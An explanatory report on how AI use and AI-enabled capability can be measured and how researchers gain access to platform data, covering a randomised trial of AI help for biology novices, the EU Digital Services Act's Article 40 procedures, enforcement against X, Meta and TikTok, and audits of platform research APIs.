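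Researchers can update the frequencies for AI writing with each new model, but they have to guess which models people use and what instructions people give them. A user who asks for plain language, or edits the draft, changes the frequencies again. If models are getting better at writing like people, each update also leaves fewer differences to measure.

Updating the method can't extend it to unpublished text, such as emails, internal reports and family chat messages. It works best for organisations that have to publish, such as employers with vacancies. It also misses uses that produce no text for others to read. Almost half of the ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study were questions, and someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension or a rash leaves no unusual vocabulary to detect.

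### Models that people run themselves

Providers' records don't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Two kinds of public data are available as substitutes.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight AI models, publishes a download count for each model. The count measures requests for a model's files, not how many people use it. A team that tests its software on a fresh machine 50 times a day can generate 1,500 downloads a month with no customers, while a hospital can download a model once and use it to serve 5,000 staff for two years. The count also excludes copies that people get from other sites or from colleagues, and modified versions have their own counters.

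Download counts are better evidence of interest among developers, since they show which models people try and build on. They also show how hard a model would be to recall. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them, even if nobody is using them.

Routing services come closer to measuring use. A service such as OpenRouter gives software developers one interface to many companies' models and passes each request to the model they choose. It publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model processes. These figures can show customers switching models within days of a release. Because switching is easy, the figures are a reasonable guide to which models these developers prefer, given their prices.

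But the group is small and unusual. It excludes large companies that buy directly from a provider and everyone who runs a model on their own machines. Token counts also don't measure how many people use AI. If a short chat takes 1,000 tokens and a software agent uses 10 million to rework a large program, that one job uses as many tokens as 10,000 chats. Token use may therefore rise because a few customers automate more of their work, without any new users.

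Both measures are weakest for the users security agencies would most like to count, because someone who wants to avoid notice can download a model once, perhaps from an obscure copy, and run it offline.

### What people can do that they could not do before

AI providers have searched their usage records for signs that people are gaining new abilities. Anthropic's March report used automated judgments of whether a person could have completed each task without AI, and found that tasks from February were slightly less feasible without it than those from November. These judgments are about people in general, so they can't show whether a particular user, who may be an expert saving an hour, could have done the task alone.

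OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examines whether people take on work from other occupations, using messages from American users whose occupations the company knew from business account information. The analysts excluded activities common to most jobs, such as writing and scheduling, according to OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work*. Of the remaining messages, 43.5% concerned tasks outside the user's occupation.

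A shop manager who asks ChatGPT to write code may be gaining a new ability, or may already know how to program from university or from years of working on the company's website. The message doesn't show which is true, or whether the code worked. Surveys have a similar problem. In Anthropic's survey, 82% of respondents reported that AI had widened the scope of their work, but few people can reliably say what they would have managed without it.

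Researchers can make the missing comparison with a randomised trial, in which they give AI to one group, withhold it from another and see who completes the task. They don't need access to private conversations outside the trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners with the kind of work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For safety, the trial used stand-in tasks, including growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

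All 153 participants could use the ordinary internet. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters found in the public versions. The other 76 worked on devices that blocked AI tools, including AI summaries on search engines. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Chance could easily produce this difference or a much larger one. The data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

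The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The less demanding measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the trial, to make up for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

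The chat logs and questionnaires help explain why the benefit was small. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners could not recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells and equipment. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly thought AI would have helped them.

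These results don't transfer directly to someone working in secret. The trial may overstate the help such a person would get, because it supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and switched off the safety filters. It may also understate that help, because a determined person could spend longer learning to use the models, and the models have improved. By the time Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, Anthropic alone had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, neither of which the participants had used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

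Such trials will also become harder to repeat. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group admitted they had occasionally used AI to study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. As more people learn with AI from school onwards, researchers will find fewer volunteers who developed their skills without it, and blocking AI for eight weeks will no longer create a group unaffected by it.

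An experiment also can't show how many people will attempt a task. Suppose beginners succeed 10% of the time without AI and 14% of the time with it. If 100 people a year try, AI adds four successes, and if 10,000 do, it adds 400. A trial can estimate the two percentages, but counting attempts requires observing what people do, and the most dangerous tasks are attempted in private.

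## Laws and company programmes that give researchers platform data

Outsiders need data about a large online service to study what people do on it, and for years some companies provided it voluntarily. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month from its whole archive for free. Researchers and journalists studied Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which public posts were spreading and how many reactions they got. Twitter withdrew its research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

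X and Meta both kept some form of access on narrower terms. X sells its data. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply to use it, but most commercial newsrooms, which had relied on CrowdTangle, don't qualify. TikTok lets approved researchers query its data through a research API. Applicants must work for a non-profit institution, get approval from its ethics committee and accept TikTok's terms. The API provides account information only for public accounts whose owners are 18 or over. The age limit protects children, but it also stops researchers from using the API to study what teenagers post, and it excludes fake accounts that give an age under 18.

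A company that offers data voluntarily can stop doing so. A team that began a five-year study of Twitter in 2021 would have lost its free data in the second or third year.

### Public and non-public data in EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers have one route to public data and another to data that only the company can see.

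Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company for any publicly accessible data on its service. They apply directly to the company, and no regulator vets them. According to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research body, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research needs. They don't need a university post, so staff of campaign groups and other non-profits can qualify. The company must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

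Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain data that is not public. Digital Services Coordinators, the national regulators that enforce the DSA in each member state, vet the applicants. Applicants must meet all the conditions for access to public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure for vetted researchers to request platform data. Examples of what they can request include the posts each user was shown, the data a company uses to personalise recommendations, records of moderated content and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares what they do.

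Some of this data would fill gaps in public data. Researchers who find a covert network can usually count only its followers and likes, but the company's records show who saw the posts. Companies' A/B tests could help measure rare harms because they can include tens of thousands of participants, more than most academic trials can recruit. However, the company would still have to record the harm, and it may never have tested the feature that researchers want to study.

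Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and mental well-being. Studies of influence operations or of people who become dependent on a service fit easily. Research into who gains access to AI capabilities mostly doesn't fit, though someone studying whether beginners seek help with malicious software could point to public security. An economist studying whether small firms now use a chatbot to analyse their sales would struggle to name a systemic risk.

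### A request for non-public data, step by step

Suppose a researcher at a university in Milan wants to know how often Instagram recommended posts about self-harm to Italian teenagers before and after Meta changed its recommendation system. The researcher can't find this out from public data because only Meta knows what each teenager saw.

The researcher starts with Meta's data catalogue. Every designated company must publish one, describing the data it holds and how researchers might get access to it. Catalogues don't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists. *Who gets to see inside?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies this as a practical obstacle.

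The researcher then applies through an online portal, open since 29 October 2025. Meta's EU headquarters is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on the application. The researcher can apply to it directly or through the Italian regulator, which would make an initial assessment and pass the application on. In its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own regulator because it expects a high volume of applications. Many of the largest American and Chinese platforms, including X and TikTok, also have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

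The application must cover:

- who the applicants are, with proof that they belong to a research organisation and a declaration that they are independent of commercial interests
- who pays for the project, how much and for how long
- what data the researcher wants, and why the project needs that much of it for that long
- what could go wrong with privacy and security, and how the researcher will prevent it
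- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

If public data or another source might be enough, the researcher has to explain why it isn't, for example because it is unreliable. Requesting every Italian teenager's complete viewing history would be hard to justify as proportionate, so the researcher would do better to ask for a random sample over a few months. The data are personal and some are about health, so the application must name a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and show that the researcher has assessed the risks to the teenagers.

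The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the application, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" that sets when Meta must give access, when access ends and on what conditions. It can have Meta send the data to the university. For sensitive data, it can instead require a secure processing environment, where the researcher logs in under a personal identity to analyse the data, the operator records every access, and no data leaves. The regulator also publishes a summary of the request.

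Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. In either case it must propose another way of meeting the request. A company that says encryption prevents it from reading the data has to substantiate this, and the regulator considers whether the obstacle is permanent. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

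The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. If Meta still disagrees, it has five working days to propose mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline. If the regulator accepts, they have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and up to 40 more to reach agreement. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, though Meta can go to court at any point.

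If every stage took the maximum time, the researcher would wait 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. That excludes public holidays, extensions, lawsuits and the time Meta needs to prepare the data. This delay matters little to a study of last year's recommendations, but to get data on a covert campaign before an election, researchers would have to apply months before anyone knew that the campaign existed. Public data under Article 40(12), which companies should provide in real time if they can, is much better suited to catching an operation in progress.

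Once access begins, Meta must explain the data with codebooks and change logs. Unless the reasoned request allows it, Meta can't restrict which standard software the researcher uses or require the researcher to delete the data on Meta's schedule. Company terms often include such restrictions, and forced deletion can prevent another team from checking a result.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

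Researchers have no quick remedy when a company refuses them data. The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest services, but it looks for patterns of failure and won't give an opinion on a single case. Two civil society organisations sued X in Berlin for public data under Article 40(12), and X opposed them vigorously, according to Hogan Lovells. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against companies in court. For now, researchers depend mainly on the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding commitments instead.

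In June 2025, the European Commission reached a settlement with AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, that includes a commitment to give researchers access to public data.

X fought the case and became the first company fined under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes three breaches: X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers, who could no longer collect public data independently and met repeated obstacles when they applied to X for access. X had 90 working days to correct the last two breaches.

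On 16 July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape (collect data from web pages with software). The promise about scraping could be the most useful, because researchers who scrape don't rely on the company to choose what they see.

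The Commission accepted the plan against the advice of the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit. In an opinion of 15 June, the board found the proposed changes partly adequate but judged the whole plan insufficient because it considered the audit meant to check them too weak. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, after which outside auditors will assess the result. If X keeps to the schedule, eligible researchers in Europe will regain free access almost four years after Twitter ended it.

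X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies that are not present or operating in the EU. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens, and that it has plenty of evidence. If X wins, it may no longer have to carry out the action plan, which it drew up to comply with the decision.

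The Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. On 24 October 2025, the Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that both companies had probably failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the companies' procedures seemed so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

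Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising archive in December 2025, but the investigation into researchers' access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into TikTok's compliance* lists the access case as under investigation. Meta's commitments became binding on 30 November 2026 and cover reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the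 Digital Services Act*, 2026). Neither announcement about Meta resolves the complaint about researchers' access, which appears to be still open after more than a year.

### What the WhatsApp and ChatGPT designations cover

Article 40 of the DSA applies to a service only once the Commission designates it, and a designation can cover only part of an app. WhatsApp's January 2026 designation covers only Channels because, as the Partnership for Information and Democracy explains, the DSA's definition of a platform excludes communication between a limited number of people. Meta had until May 2026 to comply.

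Researchers can therefore ask how many Germans saw a post in a WhatsApp channel, or which channels the app recommended to them, but not for the chats in which followers discussed the post. It is less clear whether they could get the number of times followers forwarded the post into private chats, because the post belongs to a channel but the forwarding happens in the excluded part of the app. This count would not reveal anyone's messages, and it would be one of the few measures of how propaganda spreads from public to private spaces.

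WhatsApp groups with open invitation links are another borderline case. The DSA's preamble allows platform duties to extend to public groups, but WhatsApp's designation is based only on Channels. Telegram has far larger groups and appears repeatedly in reports on influence operations. In March 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether Telegram had enough EU users to qualify, and Telegram disputes that it does.

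On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. The companies have four months to meet the additional duties, which apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. By September 2026 the figure was 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

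ChatGPT legally counts as a search engine because it can find web pages for users. A Commission source said in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is built into X. Researchers may therefore be able to get data on an AI system through the service that contains it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is already using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

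### Whether researchers can request ordinary chatbot conversations

It is unsettled whether ChatGPT's designation covers conversations in which the model doesn't search the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that only some ChatGPT users use its search function, and that the designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messages.

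Article 40(12) covers only publicly accessible data, so researchers can't use it to obtain private conversations. It might cover a conversation that a user has published through a link.

Article 40(4) is more promising. Companies must assess the risks of their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one. The Commission's announcement gives some support to a broad reading, because it tells the newly designated companies to assess risks that include effects on users' physical and mental well-being. Many of the worst known cases of harm came from long conversations, and few had much to do with web search. However, the Commission designated a search engine, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that a private exchange about loneliness is not a search.

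Encryption would not be an obstacle, because OpenAI can read the conversations. A regulator would have to decide whether the research needs them and whether a secure environment protects the users well enough. Some requests would be much easier to approve than others:

| Request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which news sites ChatGPT cites when users ask about an election | Little, since this is what a search engine does |
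| Search conversations about medicines, without names | Users may identify themselves or reveal an illness |
| Error rates of the software that flags signs of psychosis | Whether the designation covers the chat function |
| Full transcripts of long personal conversations | The same doubt about scope, plus a severe intrusion into privacy |

OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so measuring those rates may be the best place for an outside team to start. The team could do this without taking any conversations out of the company.

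If a researcher applied on 4 January 2027, the regulator could take until the end of April just to decide whether to send OpenAI a request. Even an approved request would cover only ChatGPT, not open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Companies whose chatbots have fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU would have no duty to answer, regardless of how much harm their products did.

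### Privacy, trade secrets and other objections

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving researchers access, even if caution also suits their interests. A university post does not guarantee that a researcher will handle data properly. In 2018 journalists revealed that Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer at the University of Cambridge, had gathered data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of those users had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had.

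The procedure for vetted researchers has protections that Facebook's quiz apps lacked. A regulator checks the purpose and funding in advance, and a secure environment can prevent anyone from copying the data. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Deleting names helps less than people tend to assume. If a table lists the exact times of each unnamed user's comments, anyone with the table can match those times to public comments and link many users' names to everything else the table records about them.

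Users also have no say in whether their data is included. Article 40(4) legally requires the company to share the data, so it doesn't have to ask for their consent. This avoids the selection bias of studies that depend on volunteers, but it also means that a study can include the viewing history of a teenager who would have refused to take part. People may accept this for a study of what Instagram recommends but not for a study of their private conversations with a chatbot.

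Trade secrets deserve some protection. Spammers could use a detailed account of how a company ranks posts to get their own ranked higher, and results of tests on unreleased features would interest competitors. But companies can describe almost anything about their systems as confidential, including evidence that a product harms people. Under the EU's compromise, confidentiality can change how researchers see the data but seldom stops them from seeing it. Researchers who have to work inside a company's own environment may reasonably worry that the company is watching them. The regulation lets regulators choose an environment run by a third party instead.

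Companies also complain that "systemic risk" is too vague and invites "fishing expeditions", the industry's term for broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers answer that nobody can specify exactly which data will reveal a risk that nobody has found yet. Both complaints are fair, and regulators will have to balance them case by case. Publishing a summary of each approved request should help by showing later applicants how precise they need to be.

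American officials object that the DSA amounts to censorship. Article 40 itself doesn't allow anyone to remove a post, but the Commission expects researchers' findings to help it enforce the rest of the law, which does affect what platforms take down, so the objection has some bearing on data access.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate their work, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover advertising, recommendations, the protection of minors and companies' risk assessments, but have no section on researchers' access, which is still governed mainly by the delegated regulation. University researchers will usually rely on the GDPR's provisions for tasks in the public interest or for legitimate interests, and need a further justification for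 sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. The EDPB insists that DSA regulators and privacy authorities consult each other when a case concerns both laws, whereas the delegated regulation only permits the regulator handling a request to consult privacy authorities. Consultation should prevent contradictory rulings but will add some delay.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

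The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the UK government to set up a framework that gives researchers information for studies of online safety, but the government has not yet done so. Boutopoulou explains that the need has become pressing because, without data, nobody outside Meta will be able to tell whether the company's new protections for teenagers work. Meta has agreed to these protections, which include default time limits, for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, and the British government expects similar ones in the UK.

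Boutopoulou is the lead author of a report on the subject that was due out on 9 September 2026. The report is for the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a publicly funded group led by the universities of Sheffield and Cambridge. The taskforce recommends developing three methods together. Regulators would clarify when researchers may lawfully scrape public posts, and a later law could protect those who do so in the public interest. Users would get a simpler, standard way to donate their own data. A new independent body would obtain data that researchers cannot get by either of these methods. Setting up this body will take the longest, because the government still has to settle its funding, design and relationship with the platforms.

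Researchers in the United States have no general legal right to platform data. A bipartisan group of senators first introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021, and it is back before the Senate. An earlier version would have required companies to supply data to projects approved by the National Science Foundation, a major federal research funder. Congress has not passed any version, so American researchers depend on what companies offer, on volunteers and on scraping, which carries legal risk. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over scraping in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case the following year.

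Australian law lets the eSafety Commissioner compel companies to report on how they handle illegal and harmful material, including on messaging services such as WhatsApp and iMessage. The commissioner can publish what it learns, but the reports describe a company's practices and don't let researchers run their own analysis.

| Place | Legal right for researchers | Who is eligible | Data covered | Private messages |
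|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 40(12) | Yes | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Public data on designated services | Not covered |
| EU, Article 40(4) | Yes, after vetting | Researchers at research organisations | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks in the EU | Not covered on WhatsApp; unsettled for ChatGPT conversations |
| UK | Not yet; the government can create one | Undecided | Information on online safety matters | Undecided, though the Online Safety Act already covers messaging services |
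| US | No general right | Whoever a company accepts | Whatever companies offer | Only if users donate them |
| Australia | None under the Online Safety Act | The regulator | Companies' reports on their handling of harmful material | Reports cover messaging services but not the messages |

Some researchers outside the EU can also get data under the DSA. Its rules allow for sending personal data to other countries, so an American academic can apply to the Irish regulator, provided the research is about risks in the EU. The academic could then learn which posts Facebook showed to voters in Germany, but would have no right to the same information about voters in Ohio.

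## How complete the data given to researchers is

Companies usually meet their duty to share public data by letting researchers query a research API. Researchers can't easily tell what the API leaves out, because a search returns nothing whether nobody wrote a matching post or the company excluded it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, avoided this problem by recording the posts Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts, then looking for the same posts through each company's API.

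### What two test accounts saw

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, ran one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok, both with the profile of an adult man in Switzerland. The Instagram account followed American political accounts and browsed the Explore feed from July 2024 until the day after the US presidential election in November. The TikTok account followed German political accounts and browsed the For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both feeds recommend public posts from accounts the user may not follow. An AI model picked out election-related posts for the accounts to like, which influenced what the platforms recommended next. In more than 200 hours of browsing, the researchers' software saved over 4,000 posts and everything the platforms sent to the browser with them, including data that never appeared on the screen.

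Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for these posts in the APIs. TikTok's API accepts the ID number in a video's web address, so each search gave a clear result. The Meta Content Library uses its own numbers for posts and accounts, so the researchers had to match the accounts first and then search them for each caption. They manually checked 79 posts that had no caption and 35 that shared a caption with other posts.

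By one estimate, researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the platforms' APIs. For those posts, the APIs supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok sent to the browser and 42% of those that Instagram sent.

### Small accounts

On Instagram, the 50% figure results from a minimum follower count. For much of the study, researchers could get full data only on accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts in the test feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024, which would exclude 11.45% of the same posts, and to 100 in November 2025, which would exclude 2.47%.

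The 50% figure for Instagram therefore seems to reflect a follower minimum that Meta has dropped. Bekavac and Mayer searched the library after Meta first lowered the minimum, but they don't report separately how many posts those searches found, and their figure matches the calculation for a minimum of 25,000 followers. Today's minimum would exclude about one post in 40 from such a feed. Meta still excludes other material that it doesn't regard as publicly accessible, such as age-restricted posts.

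Even with a minimum of 100 followers, the library can miss an influence operation. The Burke Institute network's eight Instagram accounts averaged about 25 followers, so a researcher using the library could have missed most of them. The 2.47% figure probably understates this gap, because the test feed contained only posts that Instagram's software had recommended, and the software never recommends posts from many fake accounts.

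TikTok has no follower minimum, and its age limit would exclude only 0.64% of the posts in the test feed. The age limit would exclude a much higher share in a study of what teenagers watch.

### Posts that disappear

Most of TikTok's shortfall seems to come from videos that were no longer on TikTok. The researchers checked three times whether the recorded videos were still online, and by 4 March 2025 only 76.7% were. The API returned about 75%, so it probably included nearly every video a user could still have watched.

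An API can't be expected to return deleted videos, but between 32.5% and 42% of the missing ones had passed 100,000 plays, depending on the date of the check, and some had reached up to three million. Someone who studied the election through the API a few weeks later would have missed part of what voters had watched.

On 4 March, 53.57% of the political videos were still online, against 79.15% of the others. But "political" had a narrow meaning here. The researchers had told the AI model to score how far a TikTok video supported Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and to give zero to videos that rejected the party or didn't mention it. The 53.57% therefore seems to describe videos that mentioned or supported the AfD, roughly a tenth of the feed, and may not hold for German political videos in general. Bekavac and Mayer don't say how many videos that was. If there were about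 100, chance could move the figure by ten percentage points either way, which would not close the gap.

Nobody outside TikTok can tell why these videos disappeared. TikTok may have removed them for breaking its rules, or their owners may have deleted them or made their accounts private after the vote. The reason matters to investigators because a wave of deletions just after an election could be a sign of a covert campaign, but neither company's API includes it.

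Researchers must also delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. Meta sends them lists of these posts, requires them to certify that they have deleted the data, and suspends access if they don't. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and discard anything no longer available. These rules protect people who regret a post and reasonably expect it to disappear, but they make published results harder to check.

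Neither API provides live video or Stories, even Stories that Instagram users keep pinned to their profiles. Bekavac and Mayer didn't record these formats, so they can't say how much of what people watch is missing. The gap has probably grown as people have moved from profile posts to Stories.

### Delays, quotas and missing labels

The two companies also limit how quickly and how much researchers can collect, as the table shows.

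| Limit | Meta Content Library | TikTok research API |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before new posts appear | Up to 4 days for posts by new accounts | Up to 48 hours |
| Age of view counts | About a day for recent posts with more than ten new views; otherwise 5 to 7 days | Up to 10 days |
| Requests | 1,000 a week | 1,000 a day |
| Records | 500,000 a week, and 500,000 comments | 100,000 a day |
| Combining with other data | Only with Meta's written approval | Not for individual users or devices |

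If a platform removes a fake account within a day or two, the account's posts may never enter the API. Quotas make it hard to study conversations under popular posts. The most discussed post in the test feeds had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to download at Meta's limit. The rules on combining data make it harder to follow operations across platforms.

Earlier audits of TikTok's API found other faults. Bekavac and Mayer report that 2025 studies by Entrena-Serrano and colleagues and by Pearson and colleagues found public posts and whole accounts missing without explanation. Pearson's team also found that the API's engagement figures were often well below the live ones. Anyone using those figures to judge the reach of an influence operation would have underestimated it.

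The percentages for data fields are less reliable than those for posts. Instagram's 42% comes from a single post, for which the browser received 236 fields and the API returned 100. TikTok's 17% matches another team's count from July 2023, when the API offered 32 fields and the website 186. The percentages also give a caption the same weight as an obscure display setting.

Instagram sends browsers some AI-related fields that the API for researchers does not return. Their names refer to how Instagram detected AI-generated content, whether a post needs a warning about high-risk AI content, and whether the app should make the post harder to share. Meta doesn't document the fields, so Bekavac and Mayer inferred their purpose from the names, and they don't report how often Meta fills them in. If the names are accurate, a user's browser may receive Meta's own judgment that an image is AI-generated,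 while researchers studying AI in elections have to rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

### How researchers' applications have fared

Researchers need a company's approval to use its API, and approval rates vary widely. Snurblog, where the media scholar Axel Bruns publishes conference notes, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. X had turned down researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission held in its decision to fine X that Article 40(12) doesn't exclude these researchers as long as their research concerns risks in the EU. It also held that companies can't refuse researchers merely because they aren't affiliated with an institution.

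Nobody can yet audit the non-public data promised to vetted researchers, because regulators had not approved any requests for it by mid-September 2026. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. AlgorithmWatch's study of Google's AI summaries depends on this route, so if Weller was right, it could not have received such data by then. There were also no publications based on such data.

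Researchers had submitted 49 applications to regulators by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They wanted to study subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. By the time of Weller's talk, the normal deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49, unless a regulator had extended it or treated the application as incomplete. Both exceptions are plausible, since regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

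*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the best-documented refusal. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't get reliably through TikTok's API, posts that users had reported, records of videos shared outside the app, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator as soon as the portal opened in late October 2025. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

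The application failed five of the seven criteria. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, found that the team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests or met the security requirements. They had also not justified the amount of data and the period they asked for, or explained what they could publish without exposing personal data. The team worked full time at universities but failed to prove their status because the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish, and they had sent theirs in another language.

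Goanta and Iamnitchi take much of the blame for the refusal themselves. They wrote the application like a grant proposal, for other academics to judge, but a regulator needs a legal file that can survive a challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants can expect at least as much trouble. But they applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, and some of their mistakes are easy to avoid. Their refusal is therefore a poor guide to how strict the regulators will be once applicants know what regulators require.

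Costs may keep many researchers from applying for data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to pay for the applications. Universities with large legal departments can break it more easily than small universities. A study of several platforms also needs a separate application for each.

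### What counts as data

Even a well-prepared applicant has to guess what data the company holds. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) also lists this as an obstacle to using Article 40. *Seeing in the dark* argues that regulators should therefore allow broad requests.

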